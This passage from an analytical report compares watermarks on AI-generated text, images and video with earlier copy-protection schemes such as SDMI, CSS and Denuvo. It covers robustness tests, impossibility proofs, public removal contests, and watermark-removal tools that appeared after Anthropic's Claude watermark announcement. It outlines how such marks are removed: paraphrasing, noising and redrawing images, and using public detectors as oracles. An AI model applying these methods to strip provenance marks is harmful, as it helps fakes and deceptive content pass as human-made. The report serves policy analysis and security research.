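### Building the mark into the weights

Researchers have tried to close this gap by putting the watermark into the model itself, so that it appears whichever method the user's software uses to choose words. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, argued that such a mark must also survive the changes people routinely make to downloaded models: merging them with others, storing their numbers less precisely to save memory (quantization), and training them further on their own examples (fine-tuning). The group tested the existing methods and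 found they were not durable.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, present a newer attempt. In the last step of its calculation, a language model multiplies its internal summary of the text so far, h, by a large table of weights, U, to give every possible next token a score. OpenStamp adds a second table, ΔW, to the first:

Scores = (U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh

The extra term raises the scores of the tokens on a secret "green" list. The meaning of the passage determines which of several lists applies, so a paraphrase of a marked text tends to match the same list as the original. The developer publishes only the sum U + ΔW, so a user has the mark on their own machine, as the owner of a DVD player had the key, but cannot tell which part of each number is the mark.

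To test a text, the developer runs both versions of the model over it and calculates how much more likely each token was under the marked version than under the original. A high average suggests that the marked model wrote the text. This test takes much more computing than the count used for Claude's kind of watermark. The test also has no fixed false-alarm rate, because the typical score of unmarked text varies with its source.

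The table shows the share of marked texts that Bakshi and colleagues detected on one model, Llama-2-7B, with the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. They compared OpenStamp with three earlier methods. Unremovable gives the same tokens a small advantage in every context, KGW Distilled trains a model to imitate another model's watermarked text, and GaussMark adds random noise to some of the weights.

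| Method | Model quantized to 4 bits | Text paraphrased | Model fine-tuned, news-style text | Model fine-tuned, answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 100% | 91% | 100% | 70% |
| Unremovable | 99% | 72% | 97% | 71% |
| KGW Distilled | 98% | 60% | 95% | 9% |
| GaussMark | 85% | 55% | 78% | 30% |

Quantization barely weakened the mark. Ordinary fine-tuning to follow instructions, with no intent to remove the mark, left it strong in news-style text but weakened it in answers to instructions, which are what people mostly want from a chatbot. When the researchers trained the models further to erase the mark, the marks from all four methods weakened, OpenStamp's least. Resetting the marked layer and retraining it from scratch was a poor option for an attacker, because after 800 million tokens of training the model still wrote far worse text than before.

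These results are better than the 2025 findings would have suggested, but they come from the method's own developers and from models that are small by current standards. OpenStamp also requires that the original weights were never public, because anyone who has both versions can subtract one from the other to isolate the mark. It could therefore protect a future release, but not models people have already downloaded.

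If a method like this is shown to work on large models, it will also raise the state of the art that providers must meet under Article 50. A company that releases a new open-weight system without such a mark will then find it harder to argue that nothing better was available.

### Changing the key

If a watermark key leaks, the provider of a hosted service can switch to a new one for everything it generates from then on. This is far easier than what the AACS authority had to do in 2007, because no customer has to install an update and no product stops working.

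Output that people have already published keeps the old mark, because the provider cannot re-mark copies on other people's websites and computers. A detector must therefore keep testing for old keys as well as the current one, and each additional key adds another chance of a false alarm. If a provider has used ten keys and wants no more than 1% of unmarked texts to trigger an alarm, each key can produce a false alarm on only about 0.1% of them. The threshold then has to rise from 2.3 to 3.1 standard deviations above the unmarked average. For a 200-token text that averages 0.65 per token, as in the earlier example, this lowers the detection rate from about 98% to about 89%. Changing keys often therefore makes short texts harder to recognise, although it limits the damage from any one leak.

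A leak also affects old material differently in the two fields. When an AACS key leaked, the discs already sold lost their protection but were still genuine. Someone with a leaked watermark key, however, can put the old mark on new text, so a match no longer shows that the provider's model wrote the text. This applies even to text the model wrote before the leak, unless someone can show that it existed by then.

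The developer of an open-weight model cannot change the key in copies that people have already downloaded. A new release may carry a new mark, but users can keep running the old version.

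## What happened when watermarks were attacked

An adversary can remove a watermark without knowing its key by changing the content until the detector no longer finds the watermark, while keeping the content good enough to use. In 2000 the music industry invited the public to try this on watermarks it was considering for digital music. The result is the closest precedent for attacks on marks in AI output.

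### The SDMI challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, wanted to control the copying of digital music. It planned to hide inaudible watermarks in songs and have players and recorders check for them. Depending on the mark, a device could refuse to accept or copy a song. In an open letter reprinted in BetaNews' *Help Wanted* (2000), SDMI invited people to test the technologies: "Attack the proposed technologies. Crack them." It offered up to $10,000 for each technology.

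The challenge ran from 15 September to 8 October 2000 and covered six technologies. Four were watermarks, and the other two apparently served to stop people from making their own mix CDs. For each watermark SDMI supplied three sound files, each two minutes long:

- a song without a watermark;
- the same song with the watermark;
- a different song with the watermark.

Entrants had to produce a version of the third file that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They could submit attempts to an online service, which SDMI called an oracle, to learn whether they had succeeded. The service did not indicate whether a failed attempt still had the mark or had poor sound quality. SDMI did not publish a description of the methods or release the marking software or the detector.

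A team from Princeton, Rice University and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, defeated all four watermarks within the three weeks. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues, 2001) describes the work and reports that SDMI's oracle confirmed each success by email. The team turned down the prize money because accepting it meant signing a confidentiality agreement, and published its findings despite a letter threatening legal action (RIAA/SDMI, 2001). A second team announced that it had also defeated all four, in a statement relayed on *JulienStern.org* (Webster, 2001).

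The other two technologies yielded no clear result. The oracle for one rejected even SDMI's own correct examples, and SDMI provided no music for the other.

SDMI disputed the outcome. Its director, Leonardo Chiariglione, said three of the six technologies had survived all 447 submissions, according to BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000). He said attackers had broken two others, though SDMI could not repeat one of those attacks on other music, and a vendor had withdrawn the sixth. SDMI counted an attack as successful only if it also worked on other songs and the resulting audio passed a listening test by experts known as "golden ears".

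The team complained in The Register's *Uni team claims SDMI cracked, and 'inherently vulnerable'* (2000) that entrants had less information in the repeat test than in the first round, because the repeat offered no oracle and no new unmarked music. The attack on a Verance watermark narrowly failed the listening test, by two votes to one, according to Linux Today. Two attacks on another watermark passed.

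SDMI therefore had some grounds to say that some of the attacks were not ready for use. But the attackers had come this far in three weeks, and Craver and colleagues were confident that, with more marked music, they could defeat the watermarks without damaging the sound more than the watermarks did.

### Why three weeks were enough

The before-and-after samples helped the researchers most. Anyone who has the same song with and without a mark can compare the two and see what the marking process changed. Against one technology, the team measured that change and reversed it on the other song, without needing to know or learning much about the scheme. Their findings about one watermark also suggested the successful attack on another.

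The oracle helped because the team could try a change, check the result and adjust until they had changed enough. Without a detector, an attacker has to guess how much change is enough, and may leave the mark in place or spoil the music.

Removing a watermark is also easier than breaking a code. In a set of questions and answers that Horns (2000) forwarded with the *Statement Regarding the SDMI Challenge*, the team explained that a codebreaker usually has to read the hidden message, whereas an attacker only has to destroy the watermark. The designer must make the mark survive every change that listeners would consider slight, because an attacker needs only one such change that removes it.

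A real infringer would have had more to work with than the team did. The team pointed out that the owner of an SDMI player could use it as a detector at home, getting results faster than from the website and for as long as they liked, and could also take it apart. Detection needed no secret key, so every device would have contained the full method for finding the mark.

The researchers blamed SDMI's plan to rely on a device owned by the person it was meant to restrain, and did not conclude that watermarking was useless. A hosted AI service avoids part of that problem. Whether that is enough depends on how far an attacker can get without samples, a detector or a key.

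### The impossibility argument for text

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under two assumptions, an attacker with none of these aids can remove any watermark without clearly reducing the quality of the content. The proof rules out strong watermarks, which are those that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without such a loss of quality. Weak watermarks remain possible because they only have to survive a stated set of changes, such as a limited number of word substitutions.

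Suppose an attacker has a marked answer to some prompt. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes a small random change, such as replacing a phrase.
2. They check whether the new version answers the prompt at least as well as the original. If it does not, they discard the change and try another.
3. They repeat this many times, moving from one good answer to the next.
4. After enough steps, the answer they reach no longer depends on the one they started with. It therefore has no connection with the secret key.
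5. A detector with few false alarms must leave most good answers unflagged, because people who never used the model could have written them. It will therefore probably leave this one unflagged too.

If the detector's false-alarm rate is ε, the simplest version of the theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − ε)/2, or 45% when ε is 10%. The rate is halved because this version guarantees success only when the original answer is of at least median quality. A fuller version covers nearly all starting answers and raises the success rate to close to 1 − ε, or 90% for the same ε.

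The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality. This rules out, for example, someone who needs a technical report but cannot tell whether a changed sentence has made it wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that this becomes less of an obstacle as AI improves, because a model that can write a good answer can usually also grade one.

The second assumption is that small changes can lead from the marked answer to the other good ones. This fails if the prompt has only one acceptable answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, but then the provider cannot mark the answer either, since a watermark also needs a choice among good answers. Some prompts have several good answers that small changes cannot connect, or can connect only very slowly. The theorem relates the attacker's effort to the number of steps needed but does not guarantee that this number is small.

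The attacker also gives up control over the content. The proof requires the new answer to be as good as the original, but its meaning can change. This is fine for a student who wants any essay that would get the same grade. A propagandist who needs a particular false quotation has to make it part of the definition of quality, which leaves fewer acceptable versions and may slow the process.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three research watermarks in 200-token news texts from a small open-weight model. The average z-scores fell from 6.2, 8.2 and 3.5 to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.7, all below the score that 5% of unmarked texts would exceed. GPT-4 judged the original texts only slightly better than the attacked versions. A version of the attack also worked on two image watermarks, including the default watermark of the Stable Diffusion image generators.

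Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, apply the theorem to the EU's marking duty. They read it as meaning only that nobody can assume a guarantee against all removal, not that every deployed watermark is useless. Article 50(2) does not require such a guarantee. A provider can comply with a weak watermark by accurately documenting which changes it survives and how often its detector is wrong.

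They also cite a limit, due to Sadasivan and colleagues, on any detector that tries to separate human from machine text. Let d measure how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separable. The probability that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one is then at most

½ + d − d²/2

If d is 0.2, even the best possible detector gets this comparison right at most 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A watermark increases d, and an adversary's edits reduce it again.

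### The companion proof for images

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, reached a similar result for pictures. Their attack adds random noise to a marked image, which destroys fine details, including the mark. A generative model then redraws the image and fills in new details. The attacker needs only the marked image and doesn't use a detector.

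The proof applies to watermarks that change the pixel values only slightly, and it holds for every possible detector. The less a watermark changes the image, the less noise it takes to hide it, so making the mark harder to see also makes it easier to remove. Against a watermark designed to be resilient, the attack succeeded on 98% of the images and kept them close to the originals.

This proof does not cover watermarks that alter the layout or content of a picture instead of making tiny changes to its pixels. Zhao and colleagues found that one such "semantic" mark, Tree-Ring, resisted their attack, but it makes the picture visibly different from the one the model would otherwise have made. This matters little if nobody has seen the unmarked version, but a company cannot mark an existing photograph this way without visibly altering it.

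### A public contest in 2024

Researchers have held public contests to remove watermarks since the SDMI challenge. Westfeld describes attacks from the first BOWS contest of the mid-2000s, in which entrants tried to remove a watermark from images with as little damage as possible. One successful method was a sensitivity attack, in which the attacker makes small changes and learns from the detector's responses.

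The largest recent contest was *Erasing the Invisible*, held in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It had two tracks, each with 300 marked images, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025). Entrants in the "beige-box" track knew which watermarking method the organisers had used but not its settings, while those in the "black-box" track knew nothing about the method. The organisers set each detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked images by mistake, then counted how many of the attacked images it still detected. They also scored image quality, so entrants could not win by badly degrading the images.

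*A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, by Ding, An and colleagues, counts 2,722 submissions from 298 teams to a contest in removing watermarks from images. On average, the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images while keeping their quality high. The contest gave entrants feedback as they worked, much as SDMI's oracle had done, which is an advantage many real attackers lack. The prize pool was only $7,000, which suggests that such attacks do not require a large budget, though they do require skilled people to develop them.

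### Text marks and paraphrase

In the version of SynthID-Text that Google tested, each replaced token can spoil five scores: its own and those of the next four tokens. Delbianco and colleagues work out the effect for an editor who replaces tokens at random. If the share replaced is δ, the share of scores that still carry the mark is

ρ = (1 − δ)⁵

The detector cannot separate the surviving scores from the spoiled ones, so it averages them all. The z-score is therefore multiplied by ρ, and the length of text needed for the same certainty rises by a factor of 1/ρ². The table applies this to the earlier example, in which marked text has an average score of 0.65 per token.

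| Tokens replaced | Scores that survive | z for 200 tokens | Length needed for a z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.2 | about 180 tokens |
| 10% | 59% | 2.5 | about 510 tokens |
| 20% | 33% | 1.4 | about 1,660 tokens |
| 30% | 17% | 0.7 | about 6,300 tokens |

Extra rounds help, but the loss remains steep, so a text just over the EU code's 200-token threshold has little evidence to spare.

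Two tests from 2026 appear to conflict on how often paraphrasing removes a watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, which evaluates watermarks as court evidence, paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which a detector had found SynthID-Text. It also removed every mark made by two other research schemes. *Vaporizer* reports that its best attack on SynthID-Text succeeded on only 14% of samples.

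Much of the gap comes from how the studies define a successful attack. The court-evidence study counted a mark as lost once the detector no longer reported it, although most paraphrased texts ended up in an "uncertain" range and may have kept a trace. Its detector also found the mark in only about 20% of the unedited texts. *Vaporizer* counted an attack as successful only if the text's average score fell below 0.5. Unmarked text in its tests averaged 0.501, so roughly half of unmarked texts would presumably have scored above that threshold. Even an attack that removed the mark completely would then have had a success rate of only about 50%.

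Neither figure measures the live watermarks in Gemini or Claude. The court-evidence study used an open-source copy of SynthID-Text, and computing the scores in *Vaporizer* requires a key that Google keeps secret for its own service. Google and Anthropic may use longer tournaments or better detectors, but their marks still depend on the exact choice of words, so a thorough paraphrase should weaken them too.

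Some newer research schemes attach the mark to meaning instead. In *SAMARK* (Huo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the model drafts many candidates for each sentence and keeps one whose meaning falls in a region defined by the secret key. The region does not depend on the preceding words or the sentence's position, so the mark can survive when someone rewords and reorders the sentences. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector still found up to 90.2% of marked texts after whole paragraphs were paraphrased. The strongest earlier scheme did more than 30 percentage points worse on average, and SynthID-Text's detection rate fell below 30%.

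This is a real improvement on the results for word-based marks, but SAMARK generates about 47 tokens for every token it uses, which would multiply the computing cost of a chatbot's answers. Article 50(2) takes cost into account, so a regulator could hardly require SAMARK today. Huo and colleagues have tested it only as a research system, and the impossibility theorem still applies to an adversary willing to change the sentences' meaning.

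### Images, video and sound

The most direct evidence on a deployed watermark concerns SynthID-Image, which Google adds to its AI-generated pictures after generating them. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with it by October 2025.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), at Queen's University and the University of Waterloo in Canada, applied nine different removal attacks to each of 20 marked images from one of Google's generators, then checked with Gemini whether the mark was still detectable. Gemini found no mark in any of the images after eight of the attacks, but still found it in all 20 after the weakest one. The group developed its own two attacks without access to Google's detector, its marking software or any before-and-after pairs, and used Gemini only to check the results.

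Twenty images are a small sample. An attack that worked 86% of the time would still succeed on all 20 about 5% of the time, so the true success rates could be somewhat below 100%, though they are very unlikely to be low. The one attack that failed was a weak one that redraws the image, which fits Google's own account that Gowal and colleagues had specifically hardened the mark against such attacks.

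Removing the watermarks did reduce image quality. The failed attack scored best on the researchers' combined measure of quality, and the successful ones ranged from slightly worse to very poor. The small loss from the best successful attack would not deter someone who wants a convincing fake for social media. Removal also takes little effort once the software exists. The faster of the group's two attacks takes half a second per image on a data-centre chip, although building it took expertise and computing power.

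Cao and colleagues also tested nine image watermarks, most of them research schemes. Their slower attack reduced the share of payload bits that a decoder read correctly to an average of 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Tree-Ring, the semantic mark, had resisted the 2023 attack because it changes the picture's layout. It held up better than most against the newer attack, but its detection rate still fell from 100% to 43%.

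They tested two research schemes for video on short, low-resolution clips. Several attacks designed for single images had little effect on one of these schemes. The group's slower attack reduced the share of bits read correctly to about 50% in both. Another attack reduced it to 17% in one scheme, which is worse for the attacker than 50%. If 83% of the bits are wrong, the provider can reverse every bit and recover most of the payload. The tests did not cover video marks in commercial use or long clips, which give a mark more frames to survive in.

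The SDMI challenge is direct evidence about audio, since all four of the watermarks broken were in music. Gowal and colleagues expect their threat analysis to apply to audio, but their experiments are on images. Watermarks in AI-generated audio may well be stronger than those of 2000, but the tools for attacking them have improved too.

A provider may also be able to detect tampering with an image. Cao and colleagues had a generative model reconstruct suspect images and found that attacked ones usually changed more than untouched ones. For one watermark, this test detected over 90% of the attacked images with few false alarms. Their faster attack was harder to detect. The test could give a platform a reason to examine an image more closely, but it would not identify the generator that made it.

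### The price of a public detector

The free public detectors that the EU code and California's law require can also help attackers, as SDMI's oracle did. Attackers can use a detector to confirm that the mark is gone before they publish, and to find the smallest change that removes it. Cao and colleagues used a detector this way and found that a milder version of their attack was enough to remove SynthID-Image's watermark and did less damage to the picture.

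Gowal and colleagues discuss limiting how many queries a user can send per second. This hardly affects a journalist with one suspicious photograph, but it slows an attacker who needs thousands of answers. In 2025 Google's verification service was open only to trusted testers. Delbianco and colleagues note that the EU code allows access to text detectors to be restricted only until detection becomes reliable enough. More robust marks would therefore lead to wider access to detectors, and adversaries would gain some of the help that the restriction now denies them.

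Gowal and colleagues write that attacks are much easier when the attacker has both the marked and unmarked versions of a sample, especially if the mark was added to a finished image. A company that marks only its own output can keep the unmarked versions private. If it sells marking as a service, its customers will have both versions, and if it publishes the marking software, anyone can make such pairs. Letting others use the marking system therefore helps smaller companies comply with a marking mandate but exposes the mark to closer study.

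Restricting access to the detector does not stop attacks that work without it. Both impossibility proofs assume that the attacker has no detector, and the successful attacks on SynthID-Image were developed without one. An attacker without a detector can't be sure the mark is gone and may make larger changes than necessary. That may matter to someone posting a single fake, but someone posting thousands can tolerate a few that still carry the mark.

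Gowal and colleagues at Google call perfect security impossible and try only to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can. Google can retrain the detector on its servers after a new attack appears, an advantage SDMI would have lacked because its detectors would have been in people's players. An improved detector may recognise marks that an older one missed, even in pictures already in circulation, but only if part of the pattern is left. In images where the decoder does no better than guessing, there may be nothing to recover.

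## How fast protections were broken and how a break spread

Outsiders broke the SDMI watermarks three weeks after getting samples. Other forms of copy protection lasted months or years, and the differences do not always reflect how good the technology was.

### Time to the first break

The table below covers four schemes from earlier sections and adds Denuvo, which publishers build into PC games to stop unauthorised copies from running. Attackers have to crack Denuvo separately for each game, so it has a range of intervals. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. The cracks came anywhere from the first week after release to more than six weeks after it, according to the summary of his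 research in Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

| Scheme | Reached the public | First public break | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS (DVDs) | Early 1997 | September 1999, player keys extracted | About 2½ years | Court rulings in the DeCSS case |
| SDMI watermarks | 15 September 2000, as test samples | By 8 October 2000 | About 3 weeks | Craver and colleagues |
| HDCP (video cables) | By 2001 | September 2010, master key posted | At least 9 years | Princeton CITP, Dark Reading |
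| AACS (HD DVD, Blu-ray) | 2006 | Late 2006, keys to single films | Under a year | BetaNews |
| Denuvo (PC games) | September 2014, earliest game studied | Separately for each game | Under a week to over six weeks | KitGuru, Slashdot |

The table omits Cinavia, an audio watermark that Blu-ray players check for, because its first public break has no well-documented date.

How long a protection lasted reflects demand for a break as well as the protection's strength. CSS lasted two and a half years, although a computer could break its cipher in a moment. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, pointed out that the break came very soon after better compression, bigger disks and faster connections had made it practical to share films. HDCP lasted longer still, although researchers had published its fatal flaw by 2001.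 Using the master key required custom hardware, and by 2010 anyone who wanted a free film had easier ways to get one.

The replacement keys for AACS were found before the first films that used them went on sale. By then, a community of people knew where to look.

Choosing famous cases makes protection look shorter-lived than it usually was. People remember a scheme that was broken in three weeks, but a scheme that nobody bothered to attack has no break date to record. Some products also failed before their protection mattered. Biddle and colleagues cite DivX, a rental version of the DVD that lost out on price and terms. They estimate that the DRM systems of their day typically held for months to years, but add that few people wanted the content and that it was available unprotected elsewhere. An average over all schemes would therefore be longer than the table suggests, but it would be a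 poor guide to how long a protection lasts when many people want to remove it.

The dates also err in the other direction, making protections seem to last longer than they did. They record public breaks, and someone who copies discs for sale has no reason to announce a method. The choice of cases probably matters less for whether a scheme is eventually broken, because Biddle and colleagues state that attackers had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to 2002.

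Volckmann's sample is a useful check because it includes many ordinary releases as well as notorious ones. According to heise online's *Games*, attackers did not crack expensive or well-reviewed games any faster than others. This is weak evidence against the idea that demand determines how quickly a game is cracked, although all 86 were commercial games that some people presumably wanted to play for free.

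### Why one leaked copy was enough

Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share digital content without permission, including file-sharing networks, copied discs and passwords sent by email. (The word now more often means hidden websites.) Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
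2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link the users to one another.

The first assumption is weaker than it may sound. It does not require most customers, or even many, to defeat the protection. If each customer has a small probability p of extracting a copy, and n customers buy the work, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

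If five million customers each have a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the protection, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3%. Protection that is ten times harder to defeat cuts this to 39%, but for a film that sells 50 million copies, the chance is again 99.3%.

Under the other two assumptions, that one copy can supply everyone. If each person who has it passes it to one new person a day, more than a million people will have it after 20 days. None of them needs any skill, and the protection on discs in the shops no longer affects them, however strong it is.

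*DarkNet*, Princeton CITP's 2002 response to a Microsoft paper, describes the spread of a single break as "break once, infringe anywhere" and concludes that a copy-prevention technology would have to be perfect. It says independent security experts had agreed on this for some years. It attributes the attention the Microsoft paper received to the catchy name and to the fact that Microsoft had until then sided with DRM. It also objects to the name, because people use the same networks and encryption for lawful purposes, so no separate dark network exists that a law could close.

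Biddle and colleagues use a similar phrase, "break once, break everywhere", for a different problem, in which a method that defeats one player also works on all the others. CSS was their standard example. The DeCSS program spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such a program. A break can therefore spread as a finished copy, which anyone can use, or as a method, which each user still has to apply.

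The damage a leaked copy does depends on the network. Biddle and colleagues describe two extremes. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if everyone interested could get a copy instantly. But if people could copy only within small, isolated groups of friends, a break in one group would never reach the next, and even a weak system like CSS would be highly effective. The networks of 2002 fell between these extremes. Napster, the first big music-sharing service, depended on a central index, and the courts effectively shut it down. Its successor Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and record companies could identify and sue them. Most people still had slow telephone modems, and downloading a film took more effort than renting one for a few dollars.

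The researchers expected these obstacles to shrink. They thought that even if lawsuits closed the open networks, students would share with friends, and popular titles would soon spread from one circle to the next because friends belong to more than one. They called for measurements of how quickly this happens. Their argument does not establish how long it takes, and a seller can earn a good deal in the meantime.

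### What a delay is worth

Volckmann's study of Denuvo estimates how much revenue a publisher loses depending on how soon a game is cracked. Cracking groups broke the protection on some games quickly and on others slowly or not at all, and TechSpot explains that Volckmann based the estimates on this largely random variation. A crack soon after release reduces a game's total revenue by about 20% compared with the same game left uncracked. Slashdot reports a 5% loss for cracks after six weeks. After twelve weeks, the loss is close to zero.

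If a game would earn €10 million uncracked, a crack in the first week costs the publisher about €2 million, while one just after six weeks costs about €500,000. Protection that lasts those six weeks therefore saves about €1.5 million, and protection that lasts until week twelve saves most of the remaining €500,000. After that, it saves almost nothing, because the game has already earned most of what it ever will. Volckmann concludes, in a passage that heise online quotes, that publishers could then remove the protection "with minimal losses" and might win over customers who dislike it.

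These figures are approximate because publishers do not release weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated them from the number of user reviews and players on Steam. Press reports also differ on the average loss. Slashdot reports 19% of revenue, while heise online reports a mean of 15% and a median of 20% over the first twelve weeks.

The FPS Review's *Piracy Causes a 20% Drop in Game Revenue, Denuvo DRM Research Finds* applies the result to games that launch with no protection, which the comparison doesn't support. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so neither the cracked nor the uncracked group includes sales to people who refuse to buy protected games. An unprotected game might lose as much to piracy but gain some of those customers.

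The same gap leaves open whether sellers earn more with protection or without it. Biddle and colleagues firmly expected them to earn more without it, because a song that plays only on approved devices is worth less to the buyer than the free copy. They argued that sellers who compete with a darknet have to compete on convenience and low cost. The Denuvo figures show that imperfect protection can pay if it holds while most of the sales are taking place. Biddle and colleagues would have had little reason to dispute that, since they accepted that protection has some effect when networks are slow.

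### The removal tools of August 2026

On 10 August 2026 Anthropic updated a help page to explain how it would mark Claude's output, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Removal tools appeared within days. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026), dated 13 August, mentions several new programs and websites, along with older services for evading AI detection that could now advertise watermark removal too. The most popular tool already had more than 4,500 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark them.

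Six days later the tool had more than 14,000, according to *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tool's developer, an entrepreneur in Paris, said the first version took about five hours to build. American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week.

Nobody had shown a break, although this looks like the fastest one in the history of such schemes. SC Media reports that the tools mostly deleted metadata or hidden characters, which is easy. Neither step affects Claude's text watermark, which lies in the choice of words. Removing that would take substantial rewriting, and the developer of the most popular tool admitted that this part did not yet work. By the time of Stanciuc's article, the tool did rewrite text, but with no guarantee that this would remove the mark. The stars show how many programmers were interested, but not how many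 used the tool or whether it worked for them.

The tools also came before the watermark. Reports differ on when Anthropic began to mark text. Stanciuc gives 2 August, as does Ticong's *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content* (2026). Article 50 began to apply that day, but existing models still had a grace period, and Anthropic had promised marks from launch only for models released on or after that date. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), published on 12 August, correctly used the future tense, and on 14 August Anthropic was still writing about "future Claude models".

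The first Anthropic models to mark their text were Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which did so from their launch on 1 September, according to 林 (2026), *Claudeの“見えない透かし”適用開始*, an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia. Bergmann (2026), *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, confirms that two weeks later these two had the watermark and the other models had yet to receive it. Cornelißen (2026), *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle*, reports that four older models followed from 3 November. Anthropic now lists 19 models that mark text.

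Anyone who ran a Claude text through a remover in August therefore had no watermark to remove. The removers' developers had neither marked Claude text to practise on nor a detector. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Constantin, 2026) reports that access to Anthropic's detector was still restricted at the September launch. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) says that most people still had no way to check a text for the watermark on 20 November.

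People who broke copy protection could always tell whether they had succeeded. When someone cracked a DVD, for example, the film played. By contrast, users of text-watermark removers cannot tell a working tool from a useless one, so a useless one can become just as popular. SC Media also sees a security risk in the high demand for software whose claims are so hard to verify.

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 put a small cloud-shaped logo on its videos, and websites that removed it soon followed. 404 Media tried three of these sites for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and all three worked. Because the logo was visible, users could see for themselves whether a site had removed it, and they would have spotted bad tools quickly.

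Paraphrasing tests on similar watermarks suggest that a thorough rewrite would weaken Claude's watermark a great deal, and a later version of one of these tools may well do that. The events of August show how quickly demand for removal can build. There was little demand for breaking CSS until people could share films, but chatbot users had a use for a watermark remover as soon as they heard about the watermark, and some wanted one before there was a watermark to remove.

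### Each output has to be cleaned separately

Once a film leaks, anyone can get it for free, but a successful attack on a watermark removes it only from the text or picture it is used on. In the example above, five million customers each had a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unprotected copy of the film. Together they produced about five, which could supply the whole world. If five million people each generate a different picture and five remove the mark, the other 4,999,995 pictures are still marked.

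The darknet argument therefore applies only in part to marking. If 2% of DVD buyers had put their films online, everybody could have had every film. A method for removing marks can spread as DeCSS did, but each person must still want the mark gone and use the method every time. If a working tool were freely available and 2% of users ran all their output through it, 98% of the output would stay marked.

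Most ordinary users will never bother to remove the mark from each output separately, but this extra step is no great obstacle to someone who produces fakes in bulk and can automate the job. Cao and colleagues' faster attack takes half a second per picture, so it can remove the marks from a thousand pictures in a little over eight minutes.

An AI-generated output with its watermark removed can also spread like a leaked film. Once someone removes the watermark from a faked photograph of a politician, every copy that people forward from that version is unmarked too, even if they have never heard of watermarks. The harm comes from how widely that picture spreads, so it makes little difference that a million other pictures still have their marks.

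An open-weight model with a mark built into its weights has the same weakness. If one capable person removes the mark and uploads the result, everyone who downloads it can generate unmarked text with no extra effort. All three of Biddle and colleagues' assumptions then hold, with the model in place of the film.

### A mark has to last longer than a game's sales

Denuvo can provide most of its benefit in the first twelve weeks after a game's release. A watermark has to remain detectable for as long as someone may want to know where the content came from, including in copies the provider can no longer reach.

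The difference is large even for a mark that is rarely broken. If there is a 20% chance each year that someone will publish an effective attack on it, the mark has a 95% chance of surviving twelve weeks, which would satisfy a game publisher, but an 11% chance of surviving ten years. A provider can respond to a new attack by improving the marks on new output, much as publishers can use a newer version of Denuvo in their next game, but the old output keeps the old mark.

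How long a mark needs to last depends on its use. A university checks an essay within weeks of its submission, and nobody is likely to test it again. A fake recording released two days before an election does most of its damage before the polls close, so a mark that survives for a week could be useful if someone checks for it in that time. A court may need to know a photograph's origin years after it was taken, and a historian may need to know it decades later.

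A later attack also does not remove the marks from existing copies. Someone has to take a copy, remove its mark and put it back into circulation. An older marked copy may still exist for comparison, and it can be evidence if anyone finds it. With films, by contrast, the protected discs still in circulation were no use to the studios once a single unprotected copy was online.

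## Requiring devices and platforms to look for a mark

Even a mark that survives is useless unless software looks for it. Copy protection had the same problem whenever it relied on a flag or a watermark instead of encryption. Manufacturers had a reason to license CSS, the encryption used on DVDs, and accept its rules, because a player without it could not show the discs. They had no such reason to follow a "do not copy" flag, since a recorder that ignored it still worked and was more useful to many buyers. To make manufacturers comply, rights holders needed either a law or a contract that the manufacturers could not do without.

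### Recorders, televisions and players

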